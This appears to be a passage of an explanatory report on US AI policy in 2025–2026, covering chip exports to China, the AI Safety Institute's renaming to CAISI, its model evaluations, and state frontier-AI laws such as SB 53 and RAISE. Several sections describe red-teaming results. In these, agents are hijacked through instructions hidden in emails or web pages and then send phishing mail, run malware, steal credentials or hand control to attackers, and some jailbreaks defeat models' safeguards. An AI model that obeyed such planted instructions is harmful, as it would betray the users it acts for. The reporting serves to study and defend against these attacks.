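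All four companies were on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. However, Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) notes that some buyers were added to the list only after the department had cleared their licences. The records are also labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), so an approval does not mean the chips were delivered.

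A rough calculation shows what is at stake. An H200 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision developers commonly use for training. Suppose Tencent received its full 150,000 chips, all of them H200s, and ran them together at 40% of their theoretical speed:

150,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 1.7 million seconds, or about 19 days

Biden's order had required American developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. One Chinese company could have crossed that threshold in under three weeks, using chips that the US government had approved for sale.

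### The position in December 2026

The November rule closes a different route, by which a Chinese company that cannot import a chip may be able to rent one in a data centre elsewhere. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another place under a US arms embargo, or to companies with a parent there. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 rates about 15,800, so the threshold is around 760 H200s. Linked data centres count together, and those already providing this much power must obtain a licence within 90 days.

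The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American buyers. The Commerce Department cited the risk that chips sent there would end up elsewhere. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, according to the department's export control bureau (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

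By then, Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, to China after selling $2.4 billion worth in its latest quarter, Betz (2026) reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*. Nvidia left Chinese data centre sales out of its next forecast. Its chair, Harvey Jones, told Bloomberg that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace" (*Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026).

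Smuggling weakens both the controls and the case for selling. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang told senators at the December hearing that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, and argued that no company could stop smuggling alone. Nvidia has developed technology to detect smuggling. If buyers can obtain restricted chips illegally, licensed sales add to a supply that the US government does not fully control.

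The senators' criticism came from both parties. The committee's Republican chair, Tim Scott, opened by saying that "our national security was jeopardized" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, wanted to know why the government had let Huang put profits ahead of security. The committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department had issued the licences, in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

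## The US institute loses the word safety, February 2025 to March 2026

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left on 5 February 2025 after a year in the post, shortly before Howard Lutnick took over the Commerce Department. Insurance Journal (2025) noted that her departure left the institute's direction under Trump open. The American delegation to the Paris summit the following week included none of the institute's staff, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025).

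Then the institute seemed likely to disappear in a round of job cuts. On 19 February, Axios reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, about 15% of its workforce. All NIST's probationary employees, mostly recent hires with little job protection, expected to be dismissed. The institute was barely a year old, so many of its staff were probably still on probation. The cuts would also have removed more than half the staff of the programme that subsidises American chip factories. Fortune (2025) judged the institute "effectively done for". Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported more cautiously that some employees had received verbal notice but that officials had not decided how many would go.

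The actual cuts were much smaller. Axios (2025) reported that NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees on 3 March, 42 of them from the chip offices and none of them technical staff. The institute's scientists therefore kept their jobs in the first round, though those with other job offers now had a strong reason to accept one. NIST was also short of permanent leaders. In slides dated 10 June, NIST (2025) listed seven officials under "leadership changes", six of them in acting posts. The agency's director was also serving in an acting capacity.

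### New instructions for research partners

By the end of March 2025, NIST had told members of the institute's consortium to give priority to "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness", according to Smith (2025), in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science*. The wording closely follows Trump's January order on AI. NIST also deleted "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected members to contribute. Its original notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), had listed those three among 17 fields of expertise, along with red-teaming, measurement and economic analysis.

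A researcher who studied how models fail could continue that work under another of those headings. Fairness research was harder to relabel. Smith objects, as her title puts it, that bias in AI is a scientific matter. If a hiring model wrongly rejects one group of applicants twice as often as another, a tester can measure the difference without taking a political position, although people may disagree about what to do next. Measuring "ideological bias" is harder because someone first has to decide which answers are neutral.

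The consortium's work on chemical and biological security, an area the administration cared about, also suffered. When NIST (2026) reorganised the consortium in May 2026, it announced that it was restarting the task group on the subject, so the group must have stopped at some point. Existing members had to sign an amendment accepting the changes.

### The mandate of 3 June 2025

Lutnick announced on 3 June that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed inside NIST. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists CAISI's tasks. The table compares them with the work the institute and its consortium had taken on under Biden.

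| Subject | Under Biden | From June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Voluntary guidelines for safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Voluntary standards, and guidelines on measuring and improving security | Narrowed |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators | Kept |
| Dangerous abilities | Tests and guidance on abilities that could cause harm, including hacking and biology | Unclassified tests of "demonstrable risks", such as hacking, biology and chemical weapons | Kept, in narrower words |
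| Other agencies | A taskforce with defence, energy, homeland security and health agencies | Joint tests and methods with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies | Kept |
| AI-generated content | Tools for showing whether content is authentic | Not mentioned | Dropped |
| Fairness, privacy and effects on society | Research and guidance | Not mentioned | Dropped |
| Foreign models | No separate task | Assessment of adversaries' models, their spread, hidden flaws and foreign influence | Added |
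| Foreign governments | Shared research and test methods with allies | Resistance to "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and US dominance of AI standards | New purpose |

The word "demonstrable" favours dangers that are easier to test for. A tester can demonstrate hacking ability by having a model break into a practice network, but showing that a model would deceive its overseers in a situation that has not yet arisen is much harder. Lutnick's list omits loss of human control, but it is not exhaustive, and the department also promised to look for threats in systems "developed in the U.S. and abroad". Adversaries' systems were the only ones it told CAISI to check for covert, malicious behaviour.

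The stated reasons for testing changed more than the tests did. According to NIST, the institute's strategic vision of May 2024 started from the principles that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. Lutnick instead complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators, although the institute had never been able to impose a standard on anyone. Carvao (2025) found the language "somewhat contradictory", since Lutnick also wanted CAISI to keep commercial systems secure to national security standards. The department's press office did not immediately reply when CIO Dive asked how the new body differed from the old one.

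### Continuity or new priorities

Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the change a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in a statement published in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. There is good evidence for this, since CAISI kept its home in NIST, its voluntary agreements and its tests for the gravest kinds of misuse. Carson's group also pointed out that the administration's budget outline would maintain AI research funding. Two technology trade associations welcomed the announcement, and one, the Information Technology Industry Council, asked the administration to work with Congress to give CAISI and NIST enough resources. CIO Dive noted that proposed cuts to NIST's wider budget and the loss of key staff had already raised doubts about its capacity.

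Others saw a change of priorities. Carvao thought the emphasis had moved from safety to secure innovation. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* contrasted the new mandate with Kelly's aims in March 2024, which were to reduce the risks of models and to watermark AI-generated content. It also drew attention to CAISI's new international role. That role creates a conflict of interest, because publishing a serious flaw in an American model gives foreign regulators an argument for the rules CAISI is supposed to resist. MeriTalk reported that CAISI later renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the administration's priorities.

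The publication record supports the second view more strongly than the mandate does. In late 2024 the institute published scores from its pre-release tests of two American models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. On NIST's list of CAISI's work since the renaming, all the evaluations of specific models are of Chinese models, with American models used for comparison. CAISI kept testing American models, but the public learned about the results mostly from the developers.

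Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 reinforced this division. Besides the national security evaluations that CAISI was to lead with developers, its tasks after the plan included:

- researching Chinese frontier models and publishing evaluations of them;
- assessing the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the spread of foreign AI and the state of international competition;
- looking for security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' systems;
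- working with American developers to protect the private sector from AI security risks, including hackers.

Most of these were already in Lutnick's statement. The plan added an explicit instruction to publish the findings about China.

### Security testing with OpenAI and Anthropic

CAISI's most concrete known result with an American company came from its work on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer and visits websites for a user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI's team had early access to the product, learned how it was built, and attacked the released version in July 2025.

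The team found two previously unknown software vulnerabilities. At first they looked useless to an attacker because the product had other protections. The team then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them instead of the user's request. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken remote control of the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI's testers used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws. OpenAI fixed them within one business day after the team reported them.

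Finding this attack required people who understood both ordinary hacking and the weaknesses of language models, so a standard set of test questions would probably have missed it. The name of their employer did not affect the quality of their work.

Anthropic gave American and British government researchers access to its Claude models at several stages of development, and to the classifiers (filters) it uses to detect jailbreaks. According to CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*, the researchers found several ways to hijack Claude with hidden instructions. They also found a new universal jailbreak, which was serious enough that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of patching them. CyberScoop took these collaborations as a sign that some safety work continued after both governments removed "safety" from their institutes' names.

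OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote their own account, and both had reason to present the partnership favorably. CAISI's announcement, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), is three short paragraphs and refers readers to the companies' posts for details. Keeping a security flaw secret until the developer has fixed it is sensible, but an independent report after that would have let outsiders judge how many weaknesses remained.

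### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI published far more about DeepSeek, whose R1 model had alarmed American investors in January 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released on 30 September, compares three DeepSeek models (R1, the later R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It uses 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI built with universities and other agencies. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) called it the first comprehensive US government assessment of DeepSeek against American frontier models.

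The largest differences were in security. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow instructions planted by an attacker. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When tested with a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

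Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The scores are less one-sided. CAISI printed them again in December, in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, which adds a model from another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI. Each figure is the percentage of tasks solved:

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
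| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
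| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

DeepSeek V3.1 trailed GPT-5 by 29 points on one hacking test and by more than 33 on the other. On general knowledge it was within about a point of the best American score. It beat Opus 4 on science and both mathematics tests, and it beat gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks. gpt-oss is the fairest comparison for many users, because OpenAI, like DeepSeek, had published the model's weights for anyone to download and run.

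CAISI found that one American model, which Axios identified as GPT-5 mini, cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance on 13 benchmarks. If DeepSeek's model costs $1.00 for a set of tasks, GPT-5 mini costs $0.65, which makes DeepSeek's about 54% more expensive. MeriTalk's report on the evaluation incorrectly said DeepSeek's model cost 35% more. CAISI measured the cost of reaching a result, so a model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it needs many of them for each answer.

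CAISI was more cautious than Lutnick about the findings. MeriTalk quotes its warnings that the measurements "are known to have methodological limitations" and that including models does not "assert their superiority over any other model". Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, hoped the findings would win more support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices.

### What critics found wrong

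Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* accuses NIST of presenting trade protection as security research. He makes "uncensored" models, so he has little sympathy for using refusals to measure quality, but several of his objections deserve an answer.

He points out that CAISI presented no evidence of backdoors, spyware or stolen data in DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek's app sends users' data to servers in China, but a model downloaded and run on a private computer sends nothing. The hijacking results give an agency good reason not to build an email assistant on these models, because an outsider could take control of it, but they don't show what happens to data typed into the app.

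Hartford also complains that CAISI left out other open models, such as Meta's Llama and France's Mistral, and so blamed DeepSeek for a weakness that open models share. He overlooks that CAISI's comparison included an American open model, gpt-oss, although he calls it "hilariously easy to jailbreak" elsewhere in the essay. Still, one American open model is a small sample, and a wider comparison would have shown how much of the gap came from the developer's country and how much from a smaller investment in safety training.

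His objection to the private benchmarks is weaker, because although outsiders cannot reproduce a secret test, developers cannot train their models on it either. His objection about political bias is stronger. CAISI counted Chinese government narratives but did not run a matching test for American ones. It therefore showed that DeepSeek's models repeat Beijing's positions more often than their American rivals do, but not that the American models are neutral.

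DeepSeek's models were easier to hijack than their American rivals, but a later experiment showed that persistent attackers could hijack the American models too. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan. CAISI analysed the data with UK AISI and several leading developers. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models, and they succeeded at least once against every model. Some models resisted far better than others, and the more capable ones were not always more secure. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on the weaker ones, but rarely the reverse.

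### Kimi K2 and the later evaluations

Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and CAISI published its evaluation on 12 December. It found that Kimi was the most capable Chinese model when released, though behind the leading American models. CAISI called it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. The improvement varied by test. Kimi gained nothing on one hacking benchmark and almost 14 points on the other, and it had the highest score of any model on one of the mathematics tests.

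The censorship results varied by language. CAISI asked politically sensitive questions and measured how many Communist Party talking points the answers matched. Kimi's answers matched about 26% of them in Chinese, similar to DeepSeek's R1-0528, but 7% in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic. Testing only in Chinese or only in English would therefore have been misleading. In its first month, Kimi was downloaded from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, a tenth as often as R1 had been in the same period.

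According to NIST's list, in early 2026 CAISI also published a paper on the statistics of evaluations and another on monitoring AI systems after release, started an initiative on standards for AI agents, and agreed to help the General Services Administration evaluate AI that federal agencies buy. Tying evaluations to government purchasing gives developers a commercial reason to do well on them, without any new law.

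The effect of better methods is visible in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from May 2026. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and combined them with item response theory, a technique designed for marking exams. The model of the data gives each AI system *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success depends on the difference:

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

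Solving a hard task therefore reveals more about a system than solving an easy one. CAISI then converts ability to a points scale on which every 200 points multiply the odds of success by about three. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12.5 times V4's (3^(460/200)). If V4 had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

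CAISI concluded that V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 had matched models only two months old. It did worse on some tests that DeepSeek had not reported. One of these was a private test in which models translate software into another programming language, and the result is an argument for keeping some benchmarks secret.

In the same evaluation, CAISI found that V4 was cheaper than the closest American model, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. CAISI explained how it had chosen GPT-5.4 mini. It published the result even though it contradicted what the administration had said about DeepSeek's costs the previous September, so its political instructions evidently had not dictated its findings.

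CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) also reported mixed results. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on this Chinese model, and it refused most openly malicious hacking requests. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working software exploit, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did.

CAISI had run GLM-5.2 on its own servers but reached the American models through their developers' services, which in the safeguard tests included extra filters that a downloaded model lacks. CAISI acknowledged that Z.ai's own service might have given different results. The comparison is fair for a business choosing between the two kinds of product as supplied, but a poor guide to what a determined criminal could do, because anyone who runs an open model privately can remove its refusals altogether.

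## The fight over state AI laws, 2024 to 2026

After January 2025, no federal rule aimed at frontier developers required them to report on their models, and CAISI could only ask for access. State legislatures wrote the binding rules instead. California had tried first, in 2024, while Biden's reporting requirement was still in force.

### California's first bill and the veto

The California legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in August 2024. The bill, by the San Francisco Democrat Scott Wiener, applied to models that cost at least $100 million and took 10²⁶ operations to train, the same computing threshold as in Biden's order. It also covered modified versions in which someone else had invested $10 million or more, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. It applied to any developer that did business in California, even if the developer was based elsewhere.

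SB 1047 would have gone much further than Biden's reporting duty. Developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to switch off any model they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have held them liable if such a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. A new state board would have overseen frontier models. Many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, fought the bill, according to Gluck's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (2024).

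Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His main objection was that it regulated models by their size and cost. Newsom (2024) wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that it ignored where a model was used, so that a large model doing something trivial would face the same strict standards as one making critical decisions.

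The first point is fair, since computing power is only a rough guide to danger. But the second matters less for the harms Wiener had in mind. Someone planning a biological attack needs only a model that answers their questions, whether or not a hospital or power company has deployed it.

Newsom wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, as long as it was based on evidence. He pointed to the US AI Safety Institute as one source of that evidence. Within nine months the institute had a new name and mandate, and Congress had still not passed a law on frontier models.

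### What SB 53 requires

Wiener tried again in 2025. A working group on frontier models had just given Newsom a report that emphasised transparency and reporting, and Wiener rebuilt his new bill around it, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law took effect in January 2026.

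The law kept the size threshold Newsom had criticised. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework has to explain, among other things, how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about such risks, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects model weights from theft. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident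 must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

The large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement before or when it releases a new frontier model. It can do this in a system card like the one OpenAI published for GPT-5.5. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models inside the company, normally every three months. California thus requires companies to publish more than Biden's order did, but the summaries give officials less information than the red-team results that companies had to hand over under that order.

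SB 53 does not require a company to let anyone test its model. A developer that uses no outside evaluators complies by reporting that it used none.

All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Legislators narrowed the definition by limiting several categories to incidents that caused harm, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model that breaks into another company's network without hurting anyone could fall outside the definition, unless it also deceived its developer in a way that clearly raised the risk of catastrophe. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies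 to recommend stronger rules. In *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, Mills (2026) expected these to include reporting of "loss-of-control incidents".

Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. The attorney general can now seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity, according to a later analysis for the California Legislature. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, that is 0.2% of revenue, compared with the EU's maximum of 3%, or $15 million. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, it is 0.002%, compared with up to $1.5 billion in the EU, although several violations in California could add up. Bad publicity probably deters the largest developers more than the fine does.

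Anthropic backed the lighter bill, as did labour and AI safety groups, according to the California State Assembly. Two technology trade groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it, and three other business associations opposed it unless legislators amended it further.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. Like that law, it requires large frontier developers to publish their safety protocols, but it gives them only 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one has occurred. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. As in California, the final penalties were a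 tenth of those in an earlier version.

| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main companies covered | Developers of models costing at least $100 million and using 10²⁶ operations | Frontier developers above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Large frontier developers, on similar thresholds |
| Main duties | Safety plans, ability to shut models down | Published framework, risk summaries at release | Published safety protocols |
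| Incident reports | To the attorney general | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours |
| Enforcement | Liability for harm or imminent threats | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Status | Vetoed September 2024 | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 |

Other states followed. According to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, by October 2026 Illinois had passed a law on the largest developers, and legislators in Massachusetts were negotiating one that might require independent evaluations. More broadly, state legislators had given up on broad bills that governors found too onerous and were passing narrower ones on chatbots and children, employers' use of AI, and catastrophic risk, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026).

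### The ten-year moratorium

Republicans in Congress had tried to stop state AI regulation before SB 53 became law. In May 2025 the House passed Trump's tax and spending bill with a clause that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI models and automated decisions. The clause contained no federal safety rules to replace them.

In the Senate, the bill's managers were using a budget procedure that does not require the usual 60 votes. The procedure is meant for measures that change federal spending or revenue, and a ban on state laws alone changes neither. Senator Ted Cruz's committee therefore rewrote the ban as a funding condition, under which states that wanted certain federal funds for broadband infrastructure would have to stop enforcing their AI laws. In its last form, the condition applied to $500 million in new money for the Broadband Equity, Access,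 and Deployment programme (BEAD), which Congress had created in 2021 to connect homes without fast internet.

This made the moratorium optional in law, but a poor rural state would have found the choice difficult. EPIC counted 40 state attorneys general among the opponents, along with hundreds of legislators and public interest groups. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, opposed the moratorium. The state's governor, Jared Polis, supported it, although it would have blocked an AI law he had signed. Republican governors objected too, mostly over child safety and states' rights. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

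Few senators would defend that particular text, but the 99 who voted to remove it did not necessarily want states to regulate frontier models. A senator could object to losing laws that protected children, or to a ten-year ban that came with no federal rules, and still prefer a single national standard. Cruz himself voted to remove the clause after a compromise collapsed. Supporters later tried and failed to attach preemption to other bills that Congress had to pass.

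### The order of December 2025

Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "50 discordant State ones", and told officials to act against the most onerous state laws until Congress set such a standard.

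Trump could not cancel those laws himself, because an executive order directs the president's own officials and cannot by itself override state law. A company that stopped obeying SB 53 because of the order would still be breaking California law. He therefore asked two advisers to draft a bill for Congress and meanwhile relied on lawsuits, federal money and the powers of existing agencies.

| Instruction | Deadline | How it could affect state laws |
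|---|---|---|
| Attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force | 30 days | A court could strike a law down |
| Commerce Department to list onerous state AI laws | 90 days | Identifies targets for lawsuits and funding conditions |
| Commerce Department to deny some broadband money to states on the list | 90 days | Puts pressure on states to repeal or stop enforcing laws |
| Agencies to consider similar conditions on other discretionary grants | None | As above; states could keep the money by agreeing not to enforce |
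| FTC to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws | 90 days | Gives companies an argument to use in court |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | Could preempt, if Congress has given the FCC the power |

The broadband condition revived the idea the Senate had rejected. It covers BEAD's "non-deployment" funds, which are left over once a state has paid for its networks. Trump had a weaker legal basis for the condition than Cruz had. Congress may attach conditions to federal money within limits, but an agency normally needs Congress's permission to add one, and Congress created BEAD without mentioning AI laws. The order accordingly denies the money only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". But even an unlawful condition can work for a while, because a state that needs the money may change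 its law rather than wait years for a ruling.

The FTC's part depends on a more elaborate argument. Federal law forbids companies to deceive consumers. If a state law forces a developer to alter a model's truthful answers, the developer must deceive its users to comply, and so breaks federal law. When a company cannot obey both laws, the federal law overrides the state one even if Congress never mentioned it, which courts call implied preemption. Trump named Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination as a possible example.

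On 1 July 2026, almost four months after the deadline, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a statement along these lines, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC replied that the commission had no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement does not bind courts as a regulation can, so the FTC would still have to persuade a judge that a real conflict exists. That looks hard in Colorado's case, because changing a hiring tool so that it stops rejecting qualified women does not obviously deceive anyone. The FTC's argument would be stronger against a law that required chatbots to give wrong answers to factual questions. It is weak against SB 53 and RAISE, which require companies to describe their safety work and forbid them to mislead people about it.

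### The lawsuits

The Justice Department first tested its position in Colorado. The state's 2024 law, due to take effect on 30 June 2026, would have required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and health care. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April, and on 24 April the department moved to join the case, the first time it had intervened against a state AI law (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026).

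The Justice Department relied on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. In its press release, it objected that Colorado's law would require companies to prevent unintentional "disparate impact", which occurs when a neutral-looking process produces worse results for one group. The department argued that a company would have to take race or sex into account to even out the results, and that a state may not force it to do so. It also objected to the law's exemption for some discrimination meant to increase diversity. In *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, Cooper, Weaver and colleagues wrote that the intervention might encourage private companies to challenge other state laws.

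The department's objection to the exemption is narrower than its main argument and probably easier to win. The main argument could reach far beyond AI, because the Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under federal employment law since 1971. A judge who accepted that argument would have to explain why Congress can apply the rule to a written aptitude test but the Constitution bars a state from applying it to software.

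No judge has had to answer that. Three days after the department's filing, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung protected companies from penalties for any violation up to two weeks after a future ruling on xAI's request for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). xAI, the department and Colorado's attorney general had jointly asked for a pause. The order by the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) already mentioned legislation that might replace the law.

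Polis signed the replacement on 14 May. It requires companies to tell people when an automated system helps make an important decision about them, to explain unfavourable decisions within 30 days, and to offer human review where that is commercially reasonable. EPIC objected that the new law dropped "many important safety and testing requirements", and noted that it might leave the court nothing to decide on some or all of xAI's claims. The administration got much of what it wanted in Colorado without winning in court. It is hard to tell how much the lawsuit contributed, because businesses had been attacking the law since 2024, the state had already delayed it, and Polis had wanted a federal moratorium.

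The case was still open in October 2026, and the new law was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Weiser's office kept that date in its draft rules but promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that such a promise gave businesses nothing firm to plan around, and asked for at least 12 months after the final rules.

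In Minnesota, xAI challenged a state ban on "nudification" tools, which turn a photograph of a person into a realistic nude image. The law took effect on 1 August 2026 and carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI argued that the law restricted free speech, and the Justice Department filed in support of the company, according to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. Joining the case was awkward for the administration because Trump had signed a federal law against explicit deepfakes.

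On 4 September, the judge refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The judge did not consider whether the ban was constitutional. xAI appealed the same day.

By the end of November 2026, the administration's campaign had not led any court to rule a state AI law invalid. A win in either case would have little effect on SB 53 or RAISE, because those laws don't concern discrimination or sexual images. To defeat them, a challenger would probably have to show that the state was unconstitutionally compelling companies to speak or placing too heavy a burden on interstate commerce. The commerce argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork that mostly affected farmers in other states.

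### Proposals for a federal law

The White House sent Congress its legislative recommendations on 20 March 2026, again asking for a minimally burdensome national standard. Under the December order, Trump's advisers could not propose preempting otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data centres, or states' own use of AI. These exemptions addressed some of the objections that had defeated the moratorium. EPIC still called the framework "light on protection".

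A more serious offer came from the House on 4 June, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Two more members from each party joined them, according to Roll Call (2026). The two sponsors asked for comments before formally introducing a bill (Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

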